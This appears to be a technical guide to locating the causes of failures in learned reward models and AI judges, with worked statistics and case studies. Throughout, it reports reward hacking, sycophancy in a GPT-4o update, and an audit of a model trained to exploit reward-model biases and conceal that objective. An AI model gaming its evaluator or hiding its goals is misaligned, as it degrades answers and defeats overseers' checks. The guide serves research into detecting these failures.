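# How to Locate the Causes of Failures in Learned Reward Models and Automated Evaluators

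## What reward models and judges do, and what counts as the cause of a failure

Developers first train a large language model on a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). The resulting model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Training it further to be an assistant requires a signal for which answers are good. A training run generates far more answers than people can read, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the answers in place of people.

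A newer alternative is the judge, an ordinary language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. The word "evaluator" covers both reward models and judges. Evaluators make mistakes, as all learned predictors do. Another model then trains on their scores, which pushes it towards whatever scores well, including responses the evaluator overrates.

Different evaluators also make different mistakes, so a diagnosis of one reward model is a poor guide to another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten open reward models with similar training objectives and found large differences in what they score highly, even between models from the same developer.

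### How preference pairs become a score

The builder of a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. Such a network processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, the activation, for every position in the text. In ordinary use an output layer turns the last activation into probabilities for the next token. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe the usual change: the builder takes the output layer off and attaches a "value head", which returns a single number. The head is normally linear, so it amounts to a list of weights w, as long as the activation, and perhaps a constant b. For a prompt x and a response y, with h(x, y) standing for the activation at the final token, the score is

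r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Anything about a response that affects its score has to pass through that one vector h.

The training data are pairs. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

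Suppose the reward model gives one response 3.5 and the other 1.5. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that people will prefer the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of −2 gives about 12%.

Training adjusts the whole network, including the head, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). This is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so most of the adjustment comes from pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

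Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter here, so adding 100 to every score changes no predicted probability. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. An investigator therefore can't tell which answer is better from a score of 7 on one question and 4 on another. Comparing scores is useful only for responses to the same prompt.

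The loss also doesn't include raters' reasons for choosing a response. If the chosen response was longer in most pairs, raising the score of long responses lowers the loss, whether or not any rater cared about length.

### Where the score goes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained (the policy) writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy writes n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adds two more uses, filtering training data and automated red-teaming (machine-run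 searches for harmful behaviour), so a single flawed reward model can cause harm in several places.

A judge's user writes grading instructions, pastes in the material and reads the verdict from the generated text. The judge needs no value head or preference pairs of its own. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of software agents that use tools over many steps, tests both reward models and judges. Its scalar reward models grade one transcript at a time, while its generative judges compare two and return a choice with a written critique. For diagnosis, a reward model gives a finer-grained result than a judge, and anyone who has its weights can read its activations. The wording of a judge's instructions can change its verdict, and when the judge is a commercial model, its user usually cannot look inside.

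Either kind of evaluator can be subject to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes without doing the task better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats this as a problem of distribution shift. The reward model is trained on one distribution of responses, and optimization then produces a policy with a different one. Accurate predictions on the training distribution don't guarantee accuracy on the new policy's responses.

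The effect can be large. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a clinical consultation model trained against a judge that ticked off items on a rubric. Training raised rubric coverage by five points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by twenty-eight points, to less than half the untrained model's score. When judges from two model families compared the answers without the rubric, both preferred the untrained model's, one of them in nearly every pair.

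### Random error and systematic error

An evaluator that is wrong 10% of the time can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which cases it gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, for a given true quality of the response, its probability does not depend on the prompt or the response. An error is systematic if its probability does depend on them, for instance because the evaluator accepts any answer that contains a certain word. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

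Egashira and colleagues tested the effects of marking errors by planting them in a task where a program can mark every answer correctly, long decimal sums. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left final performance about the same. Errors triggered by a particular word did more harm. When the checker accepted any output containing "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of otherwise sound arithmetic and stopped improving early. When the trigger word was "python", the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that 85.6% of answers were correct with clean marking, 64.3% with the "Certainly" trigger and 0.6% with the "python" trigger. The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and Egashira and colleagues saw performance collapse completely even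 though the rate was at first very low.

These checkers were simple pass-or-fail programs and the task was narrow, so the numbers do not carry over to learned reward models. The mechanism should, because it only requires an error that the policy can reach and reproduce. Random error can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions.

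Diagnosis mostly concerns systematic errors. An evaluator has a bias when it consistently prefers some describable property of the response, called an attribute, and the standard of correctness does not share that preference.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning the share of test items on which it ranks the right response above the wrong ones. A model that makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 pairs has 90% accuracy whether the mistakes are scattered over the whole set or are exactly the pairs in which the wrong response is longer. A policy can exploit the mistakes only in the second case.

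Benchmark averages can also hide differences between whole domains. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether evaluators can pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best reward model averaged 84.1, but it scored 98.4 on recognising on-topic answers and 66.3 on precise instructions such as avoiding a given letter. On the benchmark in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, two reward models average 67.0 and 66.5 but differ by 15 points in one of the seven categories. Several evaluators there also drop below chance when the transcript exceeds 32,000 tokens. A describable pattern emerged only from reading individual errors: judges marked down direct answers and rewarded agents for tool calls that the task did not need.

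A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its performance in best-of-n selection much better than its performance in PPO training. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the selected answers. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models. The weakest gave worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave about the same result, and some top scorers did badly when they came from a different base model than the policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar difference in a synthetic setting, with correlations of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy also produced quite different policies.

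It is less clear why the link is loose. One explanation, from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that benchmarks contain other models' responses, while in training the reward model scores only the policy's own. This is plausible, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they built test sets from the policy's own responses.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a different account, in which accuracy misleads because it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. A wrong score on a response that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect. An undeserved low score on a mediocre response can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling there. They prove this for a simplified policy with a single prompt. Their harm-weighted accuracy measures usually tracked real training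 results better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. An investigator can reasonably use accuracy to discard bad evaluators, but not to locate faults in the ones that remain.

### Three levels at which to state a cause

A reward model's high score for a bad answer has more than one correct explanation. The cause may be an attribute of the text that triggers the error, a representation inside the network that carries it, or something in the training data or base model that led to it. At each level, calling something a cause means that changing it while keeping everything else the same reduces the error.

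Take an invented case. An assistant's answers have grown steadily longer during training, and an investigator suspects the reward model. She takes 500 correct answers, pads each with sentences that restate what is already there, and scores both versions. The padded ones score 0.8 higher on average, which by the Bradley–Terry formula is a predicted preference of 69%. Human raters shown the same pairs pick the padded version only 35% of the time. Padding is therefore the attribute that triggers the error. (Whether the trigger is length as such or repetition takes further pairs to settle.)

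Next she records the activation at the final token for every padded and unpadded answer, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. Since the head is linear, moving an activation along that direction changes the score by a fixed amount per step. When she removes this component from every activation just before the head and scores the pairs again, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so she has found a representation that accounts for most of the error.

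Neither finding explains how the reward model acquired this bias. To find out, she checks the preference data and sees that the chosen response was the longer one in 68% of pairs. She removes pairs until the lengths balance and retrains from the same base model. The gap shrinks to 0.2, so most of the bias came from the data. The rest may come from the base model, which she could test by training a different base model on the same balanced pairs.

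All three statements are true of the same failure, and each leads to a different repair: adding a length penalty to the score, removing the direction, or training on new data. An investigator may know the attribute for certain and still be wrong about the origin.

Real length biases are less simple than the invented one. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that an older one favoured long answers while several newer ones penalised them. They link the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Anyone who assumed that reward models favour long answers would have been wrong about the newer models, and anyone who explained their bias from the raw preference data would have missed the curation.

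The base model also affects how well a reward model performs. Malik and colleagues report that on mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperform those built on Llama models ten times the size. A judge's failures can also come from its grading instructions.

### Wrong by what standard

The investigator in the example could call the extra 0.8 an error only because human raters disagreed with it. Every diagnosis depends on a reference standard of this kind, and the choice of standard can change the finding. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge graded the same clinical answers against two sets of criteria. The trained model had improved on the rubric's coverage criteria but had got worse on criteria from physicians.

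Human raters are the obvious standard for matters of preference, but they are slow and they disagree. When a task has a checkable answer, investigators can use that instead. This is more reliable, but automatic checkers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that such checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. For tasks with no answer key, investigators can use a stronger judge or a panel of judges, but these may share errors with the evaluator under test, and the comparison would not reveal those errors. Wen and colleagues use a second reward model as the ground truth, which gives unlimited labels but measures only agreement with another network.

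The most direct standard for a reward model is how people judge the policy that results from running the full training with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive, and approximates it with two cheaper standards, human preferences and verifiable correctness.

Published benchmarks often combine several of these into one score. In RewardBench 2, a program checks which response followed a precise instruction, two language models must agree before a factual answer counts as accurate, and majority voting plus a manual check determines which math answers are correct.

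It helps to write down the standard before measuring anything. For length, Fein and colleagues require only that it make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same. A reward model may still pass this test if it favours a thorough answer over a thin one, but it fails if it scores a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

### The order of work

An investigation usually begins when someone notices something odd in a trained policy's behaviour or in a score. The investigator turns the suspicion into an attribute and measures its bias strength, the average change in score when the attribute is added and the rest of the response stays fixed. The next step is to search for biases that nobody suspected and for wrong responses that score high. Once the investigator has found a trigger, it makes sense to look inside the network, since finding a direction for an attribute requires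 examples with and without it. Tracing the origin comes later because it requires the training data and often a retrained model.

Last, the investigator has to judge how much of the possible input the search covered. A Llama 3 reward model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a computer can score every one-token response to a prompt, but there are about 16 billion two-token responses.

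## Working back from a trained model's odd behaviour to the reward signal

A trained model's strange habit may come from its reward, its pretraining text, or its system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation). If it comes from the reward, any of several signals could be responsible. During reinforcement learning, a developer can add up many scores, called reward signals, some from reward models or judges and others from programs or user feedback.

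An investigator who has the outputs and scores from the training run can narrow down the source in five steps:

1. Measure how often the behaviour occurs in successive versions of the model.
2. Split the responses by condition, such as the system prompt or the product, and compare the rates.
3. Take outputs from the training run and, for each task, separate those that show the behaviour from those that don't.
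4. Score both groups under each reward signal separately.
5. Remove the suspect signal, train again and measure the rate again.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to computing an uplift for each task x and each reward signal k:

u_k(x) = (mean score under k of outputs to x with the behaviour) − (mean score under k of outputs to x without it)

The comparison has to stay within one task, because scores aren't comparable between prompts and pooling tasks would also mix in differences between them. If a model mentions dragons mostly in fantasy stories, and stories happen to score well, dragons will look rewarded even when mentioning them doesn't affect the score. A signal with positive uplift on most tasks may be a cause of the behaviour, and the retraining in step 5 tests whether it is.

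### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company carried out most of these steps on its own models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

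Goblin mentions had a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and this time staff broke the traffic down by personality. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response elsewhere.

This did not yet show that the reward was the cause, because the Nerdy prompt included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world, and a model could mention goblins just by following them. The growth between versions is harder to explain that way. PC Gamer reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under "Quirky", 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default personality, while they fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". An unchanged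 prompt cannot by itself produce the fortyfold rise under Nerdy, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompt stayed the same.

OpenAI suspected that the cause was the training that teaches the model to adopt a personality. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

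If a reward signal neither favoured nor penalised goblins, about half the datasets should show positive uplift. OpenAI reported 76.2% but didn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives that percentage is 21, with 16 positive, and chance alone would produce at least 16 about once in 75 attempts. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a little more likely when one signal stands out from a long list. The percentage doesn't measure the size of the uplift, and OpenAI published no equivalent for the other signals.

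A bigger gap is that the comparison doesn't separate creature metaphors from playfulness, which the signal was meant to reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably playful throughout. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to creature metaphors, and it may be right, but the comparison would look much the same if the signal rewarded playful answers in general. Separating the two explanations requires counterfactual pairs, such as the same output with "goblin" changed to "bug".

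### Why the habit spread

OpenAI applied the signal only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in outputs written without it. Over the course of training, the rate of mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning under one prompt changes weights that the model uses under every prompt.

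Developers can then entrench the habit by using some of the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given responses. If the rewarded outputs mention goblins, so do the examples, and the next model starts out more likely to mention them. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

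Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such habits spread. They taught two small open models four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under each of 15 system prompts, then measured every behaviour under the other prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under more unusual prompts tended not to spread. Before training, they had measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their state with no system prompt. That distance correlated with how narrowly the habit was confined to its training prompt, at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Earlier training with no system prompt, even on a different behaviour, made later habits spread further.

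The goblin runs in that study used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't reproduce what happened at OpenAI. But they suggest that OpenAI was lucky not to have rewarded goblins under a bland prompt. If it had, the habit would probably have appeared everywhere at once, and splitting the traffic would have shown no difference between the groups.

### The step OpenAI has not reported

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Because that drop came from withdrawing a system prompt, it confirms where the mentions were concentrated but doesn't test whether the reward signal caused them.

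For later training, OpenAI removed the signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Staff noticed the habit as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant to the query.

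OpenAI reports no goblin rate for a model trained without the signal. Even a lower rate would not show which change was responsible, because OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the data together. The evidence implicating the Nerdy signal is good, but it comes from the first four steps.

### When the fault is in the combination

The goblin investigation ended with one signal to remove, but the investigation of an earlier failure at OpenAI did not. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, which was then its main ChatGPT model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started a full rollback the next day.

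OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

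Suppose, for illustration, that an agreeable but wrong answer scores 1.0 lower than a polite correction under the primary signal and 1.5 higher under the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the agreeable answer ends up 0.5 behind. If only the weights change, to 0.5 each, it ends up 0.25 ahead, and training then pushes the model towards agreeing.

An investigator who only scored answers under each signal separately would therefore get identical results for the good model and the bad one. She would see that the thumbs signal favours agreement and might propose dropping it. That could work, but so could restoring the primary signal's weight, and OpenAI says the thumbs data is often useful. The next step in a case like this is to compute the weighted total under both the old and the new weights. Tests that remove changes from the update also have to cover combinations, because three changes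 give eight possible versions and testing each change alone covers only three. OpenAI does not report having retrained the model on any such combination, so its diagnosis remains a plausible reconstruction.

OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy before it released the model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, as one might expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user results instead, and now describes that decision as wrong.

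### A test with a known answer

In both cases the company investigated its own model, and outsiders can't check whether it found the right cause. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, the organisers knew the cause because they had created it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, then asked four teams to work out why it behaved strangely (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

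The organisers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They wrote documents that presented these biases as research findings and trained the model on them. They then used supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model, to teach it to exploit 47 of the 52. The model also exploited the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. The organisers also trained it not to admit any of this.

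The teams' official task was to explain one of those five behaviours, a habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem. The procedure used on the goblins would have failed here. The simulated reward model neither rewarded nor penalised such stanzas, so comparing poems with and without them would have shown no systematic uplift, and there was no reward for them to remove. The behaviour came from text about reward models in the trained model's training data, together with a learned tendency to do whatever that text described as scoring highly.

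To succeed, a team had to name that cause and list more than 90% of the biases. Finding the invented documents was the breakthrough, and the times below show how long that took.

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Inspected internal features | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Catalogued odd behaviours, then inspected internal features | 31 hours |
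| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Questioned the model, then searched the data | 10 hours |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | Did not find them | Over 70 hours |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Team 1's researcher fed the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. After going through almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that responds to text about reward-model biases.

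Team 3 wrote the opening of the model's reply as a private note about what it should remember not to mention, then sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when another search, for a fictional person's name, happened to turn up one of the documents.

The comparison between teams 3 and 4 is the most informative. Team 3 never used the weights, so its main advantage was the training data. Team 4 noticed plenty of odd behaviour but identified less than 15% of it as related. It couldn't rule out that someone had trained each quirk in directly, and looking at the training data could have settled that. However, there were only four teams, and they differed in size and background.

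Team 1's speed is weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it looks. Marks and colleagues later used a small, unrelated model to rank the training documents by how similar they were in meaning to the researcher's sentence. One of the invented documents ranked 20th, so this method would have ended the search just as quickly. Features had an advantage when the search started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, where ranking by meaning usually failed. The exercise may also have been unrealistically easy for anyone with the data, because the data explicitly stated the cause, whereas no document at OpenAI stated that graders liked goblins.

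In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Like the original, the rebuilt model exploited biases that its training had left out. A version trained only by supervised fine-tuning generalised less well.

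Marks and colleagues obtained crucial information in 11.4% of samples by having their model complete a third-person description of the assistant. This and the other questioning methods almost never worked on the Llama model after its concealment training, even when the questioner wrote the start of the reply. An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder did better. One of its 20 most active features responded both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the invented documents. But that feature also responds to chemistry and to machine learning in general, and Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's importance.

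### When the reward model is not to blame

An investigator can also find positive uplift for a behaviour and blame a reward model that does not reward the behaviour itself. This happens when the policy's better answers are also the ones that show the behaviour.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model that responded to prompts containing "can you" with either a safe, helpful answer that repeatedly mentioned "AI" or a poor, harmful answer that didn't, with about equal probability. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 did not favour the keyword itself. When shown pairs with similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.21% of the preference pairs produced by its rankings, only the chosen answer contained "AI", compared with 0.12% in which only the rejected answer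 did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance.

A reward model trained on these pairs became biased towards the word "AI", scoring the version that contained it higher in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. PPO training against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Although the labels were fair, the policy that wrote the answers had introduced the bias.

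Hahm and colleagues then replaced the reward model with four that other groups had built, all of which scored the version without "AI" higher in the same kind of controlled comparison. Under best-of-n selection, the word still became more common as n grew, because these models were choosing the better answers and those answers contained it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule that covers this. Let p be the share of the untrained policy's responses to a prompt that have some attribute, and let β measure how strongly training pursues reward relative to the penalty for drifting. For small β,

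change in p ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward with the attribute − mean reward without it)

The means cover responses the policy actually writes, so they also reflect every other difference between the two groups. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.2 for mentioning "AI", and a policy's answers that mention it would otherwise earn 2.0 on average, while those that don't earn 1.0. The means are then 1.8 and 1.0, so the word becomes more common despite the deduction. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the mean, so a few extreme scores can reverse the direction in which the word's frequency changes.

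Shapira and colleagues nevertheless argue that the source of such a gap must lie in the reward signal, because optimisation amplifies biases but does not create them. This is reasonable for sycophancy, since endorsing a false belief makes an answer worse and a good evaluator should mark it down by enough to matter. The argument fails for an attribute that is only correlated with quality, as the four outside reward models show.

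The same-task comparison used on the goblins measures the gap in this formula, so it is the right way to predict whether a behaviour will grow, but it can't show that the behaviour itself raises the score. If the gap remains in pairs that differ only in the attribute, the reward model has the bias. If it vanishes or reverses, the cause is more likely to be the policy's habits.

Repairing the reward model in the second situation reduces how much training improves the answers. Hahm and colleagues tried two reward-model designs intended to ignore spurious attributes. PPO still pushed the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, and GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's at most 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the keyword reached 100% of answers, and GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers more than 90% of the time. Changing the policy so that its answers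 were equally good with and without the keyword stopped the growth without this loss of improvement. Best-of-16 selection then no longer increased the keyword's frequency.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces a policy like theirs, but a small skew in the preference data might be enough. When only 5% of the pairs in an otherwise normal dataset had the keyword in the chosen answer but not the rejected one, a reward model trained on that dataset amplified the word about as much as one trained on the fully skewed data.

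## Measuring a suspected bias with controlled pairs

A raw comparison of scores between responses with and without an attribute can mislead, as it did for the keyword "AI", and more data doesn't help. Suppose a reward model scores thorough answers 3 and thin ones 1, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers in a dataset are thorough but only 30% of the short ones are, the long answers average 2.6 and the short ones 1.6. An investigator would mistake this gap of 1.0, which comes entirely from thoroughness, for a length bias.

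Length sometimes correlates with quality in real data. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a correction that subtracts a small penalty from a response's score for every character. On benchmark pairs where the shorter response was better, the penalty raised the accuracy of FsfairX, an open reward model, from 77.9% to 85.1%. On pairs where the longer response was better, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, because the penalty also removed some of the score that longer responses deserved.

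Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem, because the two responses share a prompt and differ only in the attribute.

### Bias strength and the second condition

For a reward model, the bias strength of an attribute A is an average over prompts and over the pairs made for each prompt:

bias strength = mean of [ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ]

For a judge that only picks a winner, the measure is a win rate instead. Each pair scores 1 if the judge picks the response with A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the win rate is the mean of these scores.

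A positive bias strength indicates a bias only if the reference standard doesn't share the preference. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) therefore require the reward model's bias strength to be above 0 and the win rate under a reference judge to be below 0.5. They use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, but human raters can be used instead.

This definition misses differences of degree. If people are indifferent to flattery and a reward model strongly favours it, the reference win rate is 0.5 and flattery doesn't count as a bias, although a policy could exploit it. Reporting both the bias strength and the reference win rate is safer than reporting only a verdict. Bias strength is in the reward model's own units, so comparing two reward models requires dividing each model's bias strength by the spread of its scores.

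An earlier method, from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), counted reversed preferences instead of averaging differences. For each of 15 fixed attributes, including clarity, harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in a response and then rewrote the response around them, making the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. Jiang and colleagues recorded how often this reversed the reward model's choice. Of three small reward models, the only one trained on harmlessness data stood out for its sensitivity to harmlessness, which supports the method. But a reversal also depends on the original gap between the two scores. An edit that shifts a score by 0.5 can reverse a lead of 0.3 but not a lead of 2, so reversal rates for the same attribute can differ between datasets even when its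 effect on the score is the same.

### From prompts to a corrected interval

Whether a bias shows up can depend on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting attributes on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Across 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only attribute the model favoured. On 64 prompts asking for everyday how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An investigator who notices a bias in one kind of conversation should therefore first sample prompts of that kind, before testing how far the bias extends.

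A program can make some pairs without a language model, for example by adding exclamation marks or removing bold text while leaving everything else unchanged. For attributes such as vagueness, researchers usually ask a language model for a minimal rewrite. Wang and colleagues use rewriting models from three companies, because a result that holds for all three is less likely to come from the way one model rewrites text.

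Someone then has to read a sample of the pairs. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o often answered questions it was supposed to rewrite. When it was asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it produced a question about clothes being "annoyingly the same size". A negative tone made no sense for that text, so the pair was useless.

Scoring the pairs is simple with a reward model, but the investigator should show a judge each pair in both orders, since position can affect its verdict. She then computes the mean difference and a confidence interval. If a prompt has several pairs, she should average their differences first, because rewrites of answers to the same prompt aren't independent evidence.

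The last step is to correct for the number of attributes tested. With a 5% threshold and 20 attributes that have no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 attributes would need a p-value below 0.0025. This correction is strict, and it has to count every attribute tested, including those tried and dropped. Retesting on fresh prompts gives further protection. Wang and colleagues took 17 attributes that had survived their earlier filters, including a Bonferroni correction, and tested them on prompts they had not used before. Only 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. Both precautions are more important when a program proposes the attributes, because there may be hundreds.

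### An example with eight pairs

Suppose an investigator suspects that a reward model favours answers that end with a summary. She makes eight pairs, scores them, and has three people vote on each pair. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Score without summary | Score with summary | Difference | Raters' majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | +0.8 | Without |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | Without |
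| 3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | −0.2 | Without |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.8 | +1.1 | With |
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.6 | Without |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | +0.1 | Without |
| 7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | +0.9 | With |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 | Without |

The eight differences add up to 4.0, so the bias strength, which is their mean, is 0.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.44, so the standard error is 0.44/√8, or 0.16. With eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 0.13 to 0.87. The p-value is about 0.015.

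This is fair evidence of an effect if the summary was the only attribute she tested. If she tested ten attributes, the threshold drops to 0.005 and the result is no longer significant; the corrected interval, −0.13 to 1.13, includes zero. With 32 pairs and the same mean and spread, the standard error would halve and the result would easily meet the corrected threshold.

The raters preferred the summary in two pairs out of eight, a win rate of 0.25. If people had no preference, two or fewer wins would still happen 14% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that they disagree with the reward model. She needs more pairs for this half of the test too, and human votes cost much more than scores.

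### Rewriting twice

The method's biggest weakness is that a language model asked to change one attribute usually changes others. It corrects typos, tidies formatting and adopts its own tone. If the investigator compares an original response with its rewrite, the estimate includes the effects of all those changes.

Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting every response twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original's score:

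- If the original has A: effect = r(second rewrite, A restored) − r(first rewrite, A removed)
- If the original lacks A: effect = r(first rewrite, A added) − r(second rewrite, A removed again)

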